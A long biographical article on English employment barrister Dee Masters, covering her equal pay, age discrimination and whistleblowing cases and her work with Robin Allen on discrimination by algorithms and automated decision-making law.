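# Dee Masters: equality barrister and co-founder of the AI Law Consultancy

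## Her career as an employment barrister at Cloisters since 2004

Dee Masters is an English barrister who specialises in employment and discrimination law. She practises at Cloisters, a barristers' chambers in London, and became head of its employment group in 2016. She is more widely known for her work on automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. She and another Cloisters barrister, Robin Allen KC, founded the AI Law Consultancy to advise on the subject, and she has since worked on a court case about police facial recognition. Her arguments about software draw on older pay disputes in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantaged women.

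### Barristers, tribunals and the Equality Act

England and Wales have two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors deal with clients day to day and prepare their cases. Barristers argue the cases in court and write specialist advice. Most barristers are self-employed and join a set of chambers, whose members share premises and staff but not clients, so two barristers from the same set can appear against each other. A barrister's career officially begins when one of the four Inns of Court "calls" her to the Bar. Senior advocates can apply to become King's Counsel, or KC (Queen's Counsel, QC, until September 2022). Other barristers are called "juniors", however experienced they are. Masters was still a junior in 2026, more than twenty years after her call. In a large or complex case, a KC usually leads a junior, who does much of the research and drafting.

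Barristers also write legal opinions, in which they advise a client on the law. An opinion is not binding, but a trade union or charity may publish one to press for change.

Employment disputes start in an employment tribunal. The losing side can appeal on a point of law to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, then to the Court of Appeal and then to the Supreme Court. Each court must follow the decisions of the courts above it, and the Court of Appeal must normally also follow its own earlier decisions. A body with no stake of its own in a case can ask to make submissions as an intervener. Charities and regulators do this when a ruling will affect many people besides the two sides.

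The Equality Act 2010 is the main anti-discrimination statute in Great Britain and covers employment, services and public functions. It lists nine protected characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of one of these characteristics, as when a garage owner turns down a qualified mechanic because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination involves a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages people who share a characteristic. If a shop requires all its staff to work until ten at night, the rule disadvantages women, because more women than men look after children in the evening. The rule is unlawful unless the shop can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Employers generally cannot use this defence for direct discrimination, except when it is based on age.

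Few employers admit to discriminating, and employers usually hold the evidence, so the Act shifts the burden of proof. Once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place, the employer must show that it did not. Public bodies must also have due regard to equality whenever they exercise their functions, which is known as the public sector equality duty. A council that closes a day centre without considering how this will affect disabled people may breach the duty even if the closure itself is lawful.

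Equal pay has its own rules, which Parliament first enacted in the Equal Pay Act 1970 and later moved into the Equality Act 2010. A woman picks a male colleague as her "comparator" and shows that his work is like hers, that a job evaluation scheme gives their jobs the same score, or that their jobs are of equal value. If he earns more, the employer has to explain the difference by something other than sex.

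### Equal pay, length of service and retirement

Masters has a law degree from University College London and a master's from the London School of Economics, where she specialised in employment law. She was called to the Bar in 2004. According to *Dee Masters*, her profile on the Cloisters website, she began as a junior in the public sector equal pay litigation that started in the North of England, acting for large groups of women in low-paid National Health Service jobs.

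Masters joined Cloisters at a good time for a new employment barrister. Councils and the health service were moving their staff from various old pay arrangements to single pay scales, and the job evaluations that went with the change showed that many women earned less than men for work that scored as high. Employers had paid bonuses to refuse collectors and gardeners but not to cleaners, cooks and carers. A very large number of equal pay claims followed.

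Several of the resulting appeals arose from Redcar and Cleveland, a council in the north-east of England. In the earlier *Bainbridge* appeal, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2007, some of the women earned less than men whose jobs had a lower rating. The statute allowed a woman to compare herself with a man whose job had an equivalent rating. The court held that the women with higher-rated jobs could claim too; otherwise a woman would have lost her right to equal pay by doing more demanding work.

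The second appeal, *Redcar and Cleveland v Bainbridge* (2008), concerned pay protection, and much more money was at stake. Some men faced a sharp fall in pay under the new scales, so the council kept their pay up for a period. The women received no such protection because their pay was not falling. But if the council had paid them equally all along, they too would have faced a fall in pay. The Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning. It held that pay protection of this kind continued the earlier discrimination, so the council had to justify it and had failed to do so. The judges did not outlaw pay protection altogether. They left room for an employer to prove, with specific evidence, that it could not afford to treat the women in the same way.

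*Wilson v HSE*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2009, concerned pay scales that rise with years of service. These scales apply to everyone but tend to favour men, because women more often have shorter or interrupted careers. In an earlier case, *Cadman*, the European Court of Justice had ruled that employers do not normally need to justify rewarding length of service, because longer service generally brings experience and better work. It made an exception where a worker produces evidence that raises serious doubts about this in her particular job. The Health and Safety Executive, the public body that employed Wilson as an inspector, argued for a narrow reading of the exception. The Court of Appeal held that a worker could challenge how an employer used length of service, including the number of years over which pay kept rising, as well as the decision to use it at all. The employer would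 therefore need to justify a ten-year scale if inspectors learn the job in five years.

Masters appeared in the Supreme Court in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), the court's first case on direct age discrimination. Leslie Seldon was a partner in a firm of solicitors whose partnership deed required him to retire after he turned 65. The rule plainly treated him less favourably because of his age, so the dispute was about whether the firm could justify it. The court held that an employer or firm can justify direct age discrimination only by public-interest aims, such as sharing opportunities fairly between generations or sparing older people the humiliation of being proved unfit. Aims particular to one business, such as cutting its costs, are not enough. The firm wanted to give younger lawyers a prospect of partnership, to plan for vacancies, and to avoid having to push out partners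 for poor performance, and the court accepted all of these aims as legitimate. Seldon lost the appeal, and the case went back to the tribunal to decide whether 65 was a proportionate age. The tribunal later found for the firm. The case set a stricter test for employers, which a fairly ordinary retirement rule could still meet.

Robin Allen, a former head of Cloisters, led Masters in all three cases. He is one of the best-known discrimination barristers in the country and has long argued human rights cases before the highest courts. University College Oxford's *AI and Equality Law* (2021) records that he acted for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, in 2009, when the British National Party had to open its membership to non-white people. He later became Masters's co-author and partner in their work on AI.

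Other equal pay cases from these years were more technical. One question in *Potter v North Cumbria Acute NHS Hospitals* was whether the health service's new pay system had ended its staff's existing contracts. The time limit for an equal pay claim ran from the end of the employment, so the answer could decide whether thousands of women were out of time. *Sheffield City Council v Gibson*, on the burden of proof in equal pay cases, settled shortly before the Supreme Court was due to hear it.

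### A practice on both sides

Masters has acted for both employers and employees in equal pay cases since 2006. Her later clients in this field include banks, local authorities and private companies, and she has worked on the recent wave of claims in the retail sector. She also regularly represents women in banking who are suing over salaries and bonuses. She spends much of her time on trials that last several weeks and involve many separate allegations. Legal 500's *Dee Masters*, a directory entry whose text Cloisters supplies, also lists trade unions among her clients. This range is normal because the profession's "cab-rank rule" obliges barristers to accept suitable work in their field whoever the client is. A list of clients is therefore poor evidence of a barrister's own opinions.

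After *Seldon*, age discrimination became something of a speciality. With colleagues she drafted the Equality and Human Rights Commission's technical guidance on the ban on age discrimination in goods, facilities and services. She also advised two public bodies in Northern Ireland, the Equality Commission and the Commissioner for Children and Young People, on proposals to extend age discrimination law there. In this kind of work, unlike in a tribunal claim, the client wants to know how a rule will affect people who have not yet complained, and much of her later work on AI takes the same form. In 2014 she advised the Equality and Human Rights Commission on how far universities could allow the separation of men and women on campus.

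Her disability cases include *Tesco Stores v Tennant*, which concerned when a long illness becomes a disability in law. The statute requires an effect that has lasted, or is likely to last, at least twelve months. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a claimant who relies on the effect having already lasted twelve months must show that it had done so by the time of the alleged discrimination. In *Rochford v WNS Global Services*, the Court of Appeal dealt with an employee who returned from a long absence with a back condition and refused the limited duties his employer offered. The employer had discriminated against him by keeping him from his full role, but this did not entitle him to stop working, and his later dismissal was not itself discriminatory.

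She has taught and written throughout her career. In May 2014 she trained judges on the shifting burden of proof at the Academy of European Law in Trier. In May 2017 she published an article on direct discrimination by "proxy", where an employer or public body relies on something that stands in for a protected characteristic. These old problems in discrimination law also arise when a computer makes the decision.

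### The whistleblowing appeals of 2025 and 2026

Masters returned to the Supreme Court in a whistleblowing case under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects people who report wrongdoing at work by making a "protected disclosure". Part V of the Act protects "workers", a wider class than employees, from "detriment", meaning bad treatment because they blew the whistle. A worker can bring a detriment claim against the colleague responsible as well as the employer. Part X covers unfair dismissal, a claim that only employees can bring, and only against their employer.

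The two parts also have different tests of causation. Under Part X, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the only or principal reason for it. Under Part V, the disclosure need only have had more than a trivial influence. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, gave the example in its written case of an employee who is repeatedly rude and disruptive, then reports fraud, and then loses her job. If her behaviour was the principal reason, her claim for automatic unfair dismissal fails, even though the report also counted against her. Her ordinary unfair dismissal claim is likely to fail too, since misconduct is a potentially fair reason for dismissal. She would win on the Part V test, and her compensation would be uncapped.

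The question was whether a dismissed employee could bring a claim under Part V, because section 47B(2) excludes cases in which the detriment "amounts to dismissal". But in *Timis v Osipov* (2018) the Court of Appeal had allowed an employee to sue the individuals behind his dismissal. Lawyers generally took the decision to mean that the employer could also be liable for those individuals' acts.

Two employees tried to rely on it. *Rice (Respondent) v Wicked Vision Limited (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, gives the facts. Ian Rice was head of UK sales at Wicked Vision until the company dismissed him in February 2021, giving redundancy as the reason. He alleged that its owner had really dismissed him for whistleblowing, and he asked to add a claim against the company under Part V without suing the owner personally. Ms Treadwell made a similar application against her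 employer, Barton Turns Developments. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled against Rice and for Treadwell.

The Court of Appeal heard the cases together and reluctantly decided for both employees on 14 November 2025. According to Cloisters, the judges thought *Osipov* was based on a misreading of the statute but considered themselves bound by that decision. Masters and Schona Jolly KC, also of Cloisters, had acted for the charity Protect, which intervened in the case. Protect responded guardedly in *One cheer for whistleblowers following Court of Appeal ruling* (2025), thanking the two barristers for working without a fee and asking Parliament to sort out the law.

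The Supreme Court was free to overrule *Osipov*, so Protect needed an argument that did not depend on it. In a written case of April 2026, Jolly, Masters and Imogen Brown argued that section 47B(2) only marks the boundary between the two parts of the Act, and that a dismissed employee can bring claims under both. Their best point was that, on the employers' reading, a worker who was not an employee would face an easier test than an employee dismissed for the same reason, although employees normally have stronger rights. Employers would also be better off sacking a whistleblower than mistreating her in some smaller way.

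The weak point in their argument was the wording of section 47B(2), which provides that the protection does not apply where the detriment amounts to dismissal. This is hard to read as anything but an exclusion. The three barristers argued that the words had several possible meanings, and that the court should choose the one that best served Parliament's purpose of protecting whistleblowers. They accepted that their reading might make the section work differently from the rest of Part V. They also accepted that it appeared to conflict with a passage in the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Royal Mail v Jhuti*, but argued that the passage was not a binding part of that ruling.

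The court heard the appeals on 21 May 2026, at its first sitting in Glasgow, and ruled for the employers on 2 December. Crane (2026), in *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice*, reported that the court overturned *Osipov* and held that dismissal is always, in law, the act of the employer, so an employee who wants to complain of it must use Part X. The judges recognised that Part X sets the higher test of causation, but attributed the difference to Parliament's choice of two separate regimes. 42BR Barristers' *Wicked Vision v Rice and Barton Turns Ltd v Treadwell* gives the same account of the result. Both reports come from the chambers of barristers who acted for Barton Turns, but the result is not in dispute.

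This was a clear defeat for Protect. The imbalance its barristers had complained of is now settled law. An employee who loses her job partly for whistleblowing can win a claim of automatic unfair dismissal only if whistleblowing was the main reason. Otherwise she has to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, which requires two years' service, due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. Employees can still use Part V for treatment short of dismissal, and against the colleagues responsible for it, but any wider protection will have to come from Parliament.

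### Posts, rankings and awards

Masters became head of the Cloisters employment group in 2016 and appears to still hold the post. Chambers and Partners' *Employment*, a directory page, and her Legal 500 entry both described her as head of the group in February 2026. These entries are limited confirmation, because Cloisters writes the Legal 500 text and the Chambers and Partners description has hardly changed since 2019.

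She is also a member of the Equality and Human Rights Commission's panel of counsel, the barristers the regulator uses for its legal work. In 2018 and 2019 she sat on the equality, diversity and social mobility committee of the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales. She became chair of the council's retention panel in 2024, and Cloisters still listed her in that role in September 2025.

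Harriet Harman's independent review of bullying, harassment and sexual harassment at the Bar came out that same month. Cloisters' *News and Insights* lists an announcement of it under Masters's name, but it is unclear whether she had any part in the review.

Legal directories have ranked Masters as an employment barrister since 2010. The two main ones, Chambers and Partners and the Legal 500, rely on interviews with solicitors, clients and other barristers, and on material that barristers' chambers submit about themselves. A high ranking is so good evidence of a barrister's reputation among the people who hire her, but it does not measure how many cases she has won or whether her legal arguments are right. In February 2026 Chambers and Partners placed Masters in Band 1 of its London employment juniors, below only a small "Star Individuals" tier that included her colleague Chris Milsom.

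She has twice won the Legal 500's award for employment junior of the year, in 2022 and 2024. Cloisters announced the awards on 6 October 2022 and 26 September 2024. Counsel's *Dee Masters*, an author page in the Bar's magazine, gives 2023 instead. The page accompanies an article from January 2024, before the second award, so it must refer to the first. The dates probably differ because the Legal 500 dates its guides a year ahead. The 2026 guide, for instance, came out in October 2025. Masters was also shortlisted for the equivalent Chambers and Partners award in 2024, and she and Allen were finalists for the CogX Global Leadership Award, a technology prize, in 2021.

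## First work on algorithms and the founding of the AI Law Consultancy, 2017 to 2020

Masters and Allen first wrote about discriminatory software in November 2017, in an article for the Cloisters website. They took most of their examples from *Technically Wrong*, a 2017 book in which the American web consultant Sara Wachter-Boettcher collected cases of apps that failed or insulted some of their users. For each example, the two barristers asked what claim a user in Britain could bring under the Equality Act 2010.

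### The 2017 article

In *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence*, Allen and Masters found possible equality claims of almost every kind. Facebook had rejected the name of Shane Creepingbear, a member of the Kiowa tribe of Oklahoma, and a name check that mostly recognises Western names could be indirect discrimination. Google Photos had labelled pictures of two black friends "gorillas", which could be harassment. A set of smart scales treated weight loss as every user's goal, even for someone recovering from an eating disorder, so its maker might have breached the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Some of their suggestions were a stretch. They thought a woman might sue over a mobile game with no female characters, but it is hard to see what a court would award her. A more serious example was a company that had decided to use software that could compare applicants'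 CVs with those of its successful staff. Such software will tend to pick more people of the same sex and race as those staff.

Masters's May 2017 post on discrimination by proxy supplied one of the legal steps. It discussed *Coll*, a Supreme Court case about the hostels where some prisoners live after their release. There were so few hostels for women that a woman was much more likely than a man to end up far from home. The court held that this was direct discrimination, even though it did not happen to every woman, because their sex exposed women to the extra risk. Allen and Masters cited the post when they discussed Etsy, an online shop that had sent a lesbian customer, Maggie Delano, a Valentine's Day message about presents for "him". They thought this was arguably direct discrimination because all gay customers were at risk of offence, even though some would not have minded the message.

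Their clearest example came from a British gym. In 2015 Louise Selby, a paediatrician, found that her swipe card would not open the women's changing room at her branch of Puregym. The gym used another company's software, which worked out each member's sex from their title, and someone had coded "Doctor" as male, so a male doctor would have had no trouble. Allen and Masters called this direct sex discrimination, and it made no difference that the gym did not know about the coding or mean any harm. The House of Lords had settled that point in 1990, when it ruled against a council that let people swim free from state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

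Puregym seems to have discriminated directly, because whoever wrote the code had assumed that doctors are men, and acting on a stereotype about sex is a common form of direct discrimination. The gym could have replied that its software treated all doctors alike, so any discrimination was indirect. That reply has some force, because the title "Doctor" does not follow sex exactly, whereas pension age did. But the distinction would have mattered little, since the gym could hardly have justified the rule. The gym admitted its mistake and made amends without litigation, as Allen and Masters later noted in *Regulating for an Equal AI* (2020).

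The 2017 article also warned, not quite correctly, that service providers are worse off than employers because only employers have a defence under section 109 of the Act if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. Section 109 makes an employer liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and the defence applies to that liability, whether the victim is a colleague or a customer. A gym that took such steps can therefore use the defence if a receptionist insults a member because of her race. The defence does not cover an organisation's own conduct. When a gym installs software to control its doors, any discrimination is probably the gym's own act, so the defence does not apply. The same is true of an employer whose software rejects job applicants, so the article was right about the gym but wrong to contrast it with employers.

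They advised companies to question their suppliers closely and to insist on an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover the cost of any claims. A single claim would usually be small. Allen had represented Doug Paulley, a disabled man who was unable to board a bus and was awarded only £5,500. The barristers expected the large costs to come from group actions, because one piece of software can affect thousands of people in the same way.

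### Article 22 and its gaps

Selby knew at once that something had gone wrong because the door stayed shut, but people whom a computer turns down for a loan or a job often have no idea why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, seemed to offer them some help, and Allen and Masters examined it in a second article. Inner Temple Library (2018) dates that article to 5 July 2018. Masters's Cloisters profile dates both articles to July 2018, but the second article dates the first to November 2017.

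Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gave the example of an employer that chooses whom to interview purely on the results of an online test. In *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, Allen and Masters doubted that the rule would cover many other systems. It does not apply if a person makes the final decision, so an employer may let software monitor attendance as long as a manager decides whether to take action. It also does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, and the regulator accepted that a lender could rely on a credit agency's score for this reason. Other legislation can authorise automated decisions, for instance to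 detect fraud. Article 21 gives people a right to object to the use of their data, but it too has wide exceptions.

The authors overstated the effect of human involvement when they wrote that "any degree of human intervention" took a decision outside Article 22. The European regulators' guidelines, which they cited elsewhere in the article, already required a meaningful human role. An official who approves every recommendation without looking at it does not meet that requirement.

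The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap further. In December 2023 it ruled on a German credit agency, SCHUFA, whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Cloisters reported this a week later as the court's first ruling on Article 22. The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. It leaves the exception for contracts in place.

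British law has meanwhile moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that generally allow solely automated decisions, provided people receive information about the decision, can contest it and can ask for a human to intervene. A tighter restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data, which includes data on race, health and religion but not sex or age. The Act also confirms that human involvement must be meaningful. When the government first consulted on reform in 2021, Allen and Masters asked in *Reform UK Data Protection Law may lead to discrimination* for an express rule that processing which leads to discrimination is unlawful. Parliament did not include one in the 2025 Act.

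This matters to more people than it did in 2018. Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, described automated decision-making as widespread in business and increasingly common in public administration.

### Danfoss and the unexplained algorithm

A claimant also needs evidence. The GDPR requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the regulator asked for little detail in its guidance. In its example, a shop that uses software to decide who may buy on credit need only say that it looks at past purchases and credit records, and explain what this means for the customer. Allen and Masters thought such explanations "superficial and trite", and useless to someone trying to prove discrimination.

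The EU court made the duty more specific in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency actually used her data to reach the result. But even a good explanation of one woman's score does not show how the system treats women in general.

Allen and Masters had more hope for Article 15, which lets people see the data an organisation holds on them. Someone might discover that an employer's software uses their race or sex, or something closely linked to sex, such as part-time work. Claimants could also pool the data they received. Outsiders have to work much harder to find discrimination. Journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica had to analyse 7,000 risk scores to show that software used in some states wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly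 twice the rate of white defendants.

Allen and Masters drew their most original argument from equal pay law. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice considered a Danish company that paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Its staff could not tell how it calculated them, and women earned about 7% less than men on average. The court held that the company had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate, since the women could not otherwise have enforced their rights. Allen and Masters argued that, similarly, a company that cannot explain why its software rejected a woman cannot show that her sex played no part in the decision. The system's secrecy or complexity would then count against the company.

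But the women in *Danfoss* could point to a gap in average pay as well as an opaque pay system. In 2018 and 2020 Allen and Masters suggested that a lack of transparency might be enough by itself to shift the burden of proof, while in a 2019 legal opinion they asked for some evidence of discrimination as well. The 2019 version is closer to what the court decided in *Danfoss* and has a better chance in Britain, where the Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that the burden still starts with the claimant. It helps people who already have some figures but does little for someone who has only a rejection email.

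### The AI Law Consultancy and its website

Allen and Masters set up the AI Law Consultancy in 2018, the year given by the Bar's magazine, Counsel, and by the two founders in 2020. The notes to one podcast on which Masters appeared give 2019, which is probably a mistake. Both barristers stayed at Cloisters, and the consultancy appears to be a name for their joint advisory work rather than a separate firm. A conference biography of Masters lists the consultancy's subjects as discrimination, human rights, employment and data protection.

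The consultancy's website, the AI Law Hub, follows the regulation of AI and carries case studies and articles by the pair. They also used it to explain their legal opinions to people who would not read the full text. In her profile as a barrister at Cloisters, Masters says she has advised businesses, charities, government, unions, regulators and the United Nations on AI. Early in their public work, the pair gave written evidence to a review of AI by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics. The evidence appears in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Written Evidence*.

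Masters does not seem to have published her own account of why she took up the subject. In a note to their 2020 report, the founders said they had become increasingly aware of the dangers of AI's rapid spread and of the need for clear regulation. Her earlier work suggests a more specific reason. She had spent years on equal pay cases involving rules that looked neutral and pay systems that only the employer understood. She had also trained judges on the burden of proof and was already familiar with *Danfoss*. This is only an inference, and it applies equally to Allen.

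### The 2019 opinion on settled status and benefit claims

In the summer of 2019 the Legal Education Foundation, a charity, gave Allen and Masters their first large commission on government software. Swee Leng Harris, who led its policy work, wanted a legal analysis of two systems already in use. The pair finished their opinion in September, and the foundation published it that autumn. *Equality implications of government decision-making and artificial intelligence* reports their conclusion that there was "a very real possibility" that the government's automated decision-making was breaching equality law.

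One of the systems was part of the EU Settlement Scheme, which allowed European citizens to stay in the UK after Brexit. Applicants for settled status had to show five years of continuous residence. The Home Office checked tax and benefit records automatically, then passed the results to a caseworker. The check covered thirteen kinds of benefit but left out Child Benefit and Child Tax Credit. Women made up 87% of Child Benefit recipients in August 2018, and the charity Coram Children's Legal Centre had already warned that they would lose out.

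Allen and Masters presented this as indirect discrimination. The Home Office applied the same check to everyone, but the check was more likely to miss years that women had spent in the country. The department could justify this only if the check was a proportionate way of dealing quickly with a very large number of applications. They thought it was not, because the government already held the missing records and using them would have made the check more accurate. In their later report, they acknowledged that there might be a technical obstacle to using the records, which a court would have to consider.

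This part of the argument is convincing, although the barristers wrongly described the missing records as belonging to the Department for Work and Pensions. The tax authority ran both payments, and the Home Office was already using its data. The barristers' evidence of actual harm is thinner, because they had no figures showing that women failed the check more often than men. According to the government, 73% of applicants needed no further proof of residence, and the rest could upload documents. For many women the disadvantage may have been extra paperwork rather than a refusal. Still, the Home Office did not tell applicants why the check had failed, so they had to guess which documents would help.

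The other system was risk-based verification, which councils could use from 2012 to look for fraud in claims for housing and council tax benefits. Software gave each claimant a risk rating. Low-risk claimants might only have to prove their identity, while high-risk claimants could face credit checks, home visits and demands for more documents. An audit of one system found that it had rated 33% of claimants as high risk three years running, against an expected 20%. In a random sample of ten high-risk claimants, all were working women.

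Allen and Masters accepted that the sample was small and that the result might be a coincidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the proportion of women in the high-risk group. If half were women, a random sample of ten would be all women only about once in a thousand times, but if four fifths were women, it would happen about once in nine. The audit gave them a reason to ask questions, but no public information explained how the software worked, and the councils' equality assessments that they had seen were mostly superficial. Using the *Danfoss* argument, they said that, given some evidence of discrimination and a complete lack of transparency, the council should have to prove that its system was fair. They also thought that some councils were leaving the decision entirely to software, contrary to Article 22.

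The opinion was advice to a charity, so neither the Home Office nor any council had to respond to it. In The Legal Education Foundation's announcement, Harris said there might well be grounds for a legal challenge. The two barristers predicted such claims would be "the next battle ground over the coming decades".

One of the first rulings on a similar point went against them. During the pandemic the tax authority calculated grants for self-employed people from their past profits, without allowing for maternity leave. A charity challenged the scheme and lost in the Administrative Court in 2021. In *Just because it is quicker to use a machine, is it consistent*, Masters and Allen criticised the judge for accepting that a machine's speed and low cost could justify discrimination. The Court of Appeal later agreed with the charity that the scheme disadvantaged women who had taken maternity leave,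 but it too found the scheme justified. But the grants were an emergency measure, and the tax authority's records did not show who had been on maternity leave. The Home Office had more time, and the government already held the data it needed.

Later evidence on benefits software gives some support to their concerns. Counsel reports that the Department for Work and Pensions analysed a system for checking requests for benefit advances and found significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. This is a different system, and Counsel does not list sex among the disparities.

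### The Equinet report

Equinet, a network of 49 European equality bodies such as Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, commissioned Allen and Masters in the same summer. Its board had noticed that no European study dealt with AI and equality, and it wanted to know how its members could apply existing law. The pair surveyed the members, received responses from 30 organisations and held meetings in Paris, Brussels and Berlin. Most of the equality bodies knew little about how their own countries were using AI. Unsurprisingly, the public rarely complained to them about it, since people seldom know that software has made a decision about them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Allen and Masters, 2019), an article from the same period in *ERA Forum*, the journal of the Academy of European Law, covered the relevant law.

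The report, published in June 2020, reused the examples of the gym, the settlement scheme and the benefit checks, and added facial recognition. It argued that a user of this technology would struggle to justify errors that fall more heavily on women and ethnic minorities. A University of Essex study of police trials in London had found that 64% of the verified matches were wrong, so the technology was not achieving its aim. The report also argued that if a fairer system was available, the police or company should have used it.

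The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a balanced set of faces to test three commercial products, which misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but of no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Allen and Masters mistakenly wrote that the researchers then trained software on a more balanced set and got better results. The study also concerned software that tells men from women, not software that recognises individuals. The legal point still holds, because American government tests in 2019 found large differences in error rates between ethnic groups in many products, though not in all of them.

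Allen and Masters also made a bolder prediction, that courts would read ethical principles into the test for justifying indirect discrimination, and that some ordinary commercial uses of facial recognition could therefore never pass it. The principles came from an expert group advising the European Commission, which had said that AI should serve individual and collective well-being and that people should be able to get an explanation of important decisions. The prediction was optimistic, because guidelines of this kind are not law and courts had long accepted ordinary business needs as legitimate aims.

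Their discussion of recent cases was better supported. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined large amounts of personal data to look for benefit fraud. The government said the system was fairly simple but refused to disclose how it worked, so the court largely accepted the claimants' description of it. The court decided the case on privacy and did not find discrimination, although the risk of hidden bias counted against the system. This is close to the reasoning in *Danfoss*. Their report also criticised a 2019 English ruling on facial recognition in South Wales, in which the High Court dismissed an equality argument for lack of firm evidence that the software was biased. They pointed out that there was no evidence because the system was not transparent. Two months after the report, the Court of Appeal reversed that part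 of the ruling because the police had never properly checked the software for bias.

Allen and Masters made 30 recommendations, 17 of them to equality bodies. They said each body should set up a team on AI, consider hiring data scientists, look for gaps in its country's law and bring test cases. They said governments should fund this work and publish what AI they use, perhaps in a register. They also wanted the EU to make sure that trade agreements protecting companies' source code did not prevent investigations into discrimination.

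The report was well received by the people it was written for. In her preface, Helena Dalli, then European Commissioner for Equality, endorsed its call for well-funded equality bodies. Equinet drew on it for a position paper on the EU's planned AI law (Equinet, 2022), and later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* that the report had "laid the groundwork" for the network's work on AI. An official at Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission developed a guide with the same title, Equinet's *Good Practice Guide*. According to its conference slides, the commission has also published case studies for councils that buy AI systems. Allen and Masters had recommended guidance of this kind, but there is no sign that it was their idea.

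The academic paper *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* also repeats the report's advice that equality bodies need guidance and adequate powers. It adds that AI threatens privacy and physical safety too, which are largely outside these bodies' remit. In 2024 the EU adopted two directives setting minimum standards for the independence, resources and powers of equality bodies. Allen and Masters had asked for similar standards, but the European Commission had been recommending them since 2018.

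## Advice to unions, regulators and the UN, and a draft law on AI at work, since 2020

When Allen and Masters founded the AI Law Consultancy, they expected AI to matter mainly for people who buy goods and use services. They changed their minds during the pandemic, when employers were monitoring staff who worked at home and more of them were using software to decide who got a job, a shift or a warning. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation most British unions belong to, asked the two barristers to review the law on AI at work and published their opinion on 25 March 2021.

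### The 2021 opinion for the TUC

In *Technology Managing People*, Allen and Masters (2021) reached 15 conclusions about the law and made 17 recommendations. One of their examples was a woman whose employer used software to track absences. She had often been off work with stress and was on a final written warning, but her attendance had recovered. Then she had to miss work again and had a doctor's note. The software did not process the note properly and treated the absence as unauthorised. A manager relied on the software and dismissed her.

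If the woman was an employee with two years' service, she could probably win a claim for unfair dismissal by producing the note. Otherwise she could not bring that claim. Data protection law requires employers to use accurate data, but she would have to enforce it in the ordinary courts, which are slower and more expensive than an employment tribunal. The barristers proposed a new tribunal claim for anyone who is dismissed or otherwise mistreated because of inaccurate data, whatever their status or length of service.

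They said the dismissal would also be unfair if nobody could understand how the software had reached its result, because the decision would not be transparent. That conclusion is less certain, because a tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably, and it might accept that a manager could rely on a system that had generally worked well.

They were fairly optimistic about the Equality Act. In their view an algorithm is a "provision, criterion or practice", the Act's term for the kind of rule that can discriminate indirectly. A court in Bologna had recently reached a similar result under Italian law, finding that the delivery company Deliveroo discriminated when its app ranked riders by reliability without accounting for why they had cancelled a shift. The harder problem was detecting discrimination, since a woman who never sees a job advert has no reason to complain about it. In a study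 covering 191 countries, men were 20% more likely than women to see a neutrally worded Facebook advert for jobs in science and technology.

The barristers therefore wanted employers to keep a register of their AI systems and to give personal explanations of important decisions. They also went further than their earlier argument from *Danfoss* by asking Parliament to put the whole burden of proof on the employer from the start. Everyone who helped build, supply or use a discriminatory system would be liable unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination.

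The opinion was less reliable on human review. The barristers wrote that employees had no automatic right to it when an employer relied on the employment contract to justify a fully automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gave employees that right, in a paragraph they quoted in the opinion. The gap was in decisions where a person played some part, which the barristers' proposed right to human review would also have covered. They also recommended a right to disconnect from work, a duty to consult unions about AI, and a right for workers to collect and pool data about their own workplace.

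They advised the TUC not to make a separate AI Act its main goal, arguing that Parliament had little time for large new bills and that employment law had usually grown by amendment. They hoped instead to add their proposals to an Employment Bill that the government had promised in December 2019 but never introduced.

The TUC published a manifesto alongside the opinion, which it used to warn of "huge gaps" in the law. It also cited the opinion in *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. The TUC reported in the submission that 8% of black and minority ethnic workers and 4% of white workers said their employer tracked staff's exact movements through handheld or wearable devices.

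### Work for regulators, the UN and the government

While writing the opinion, Allen and Masters also trained UK regulators on AI and discrimination. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, commissioned the course. The pair designed and taught it in late 2020 and early 2021 with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the British government's advisory body on AI. Cloisters says regulators in France and Spain have since taken the course too. The two barristers had also helped the centre prepare its 2020 review of bias in algorithms.

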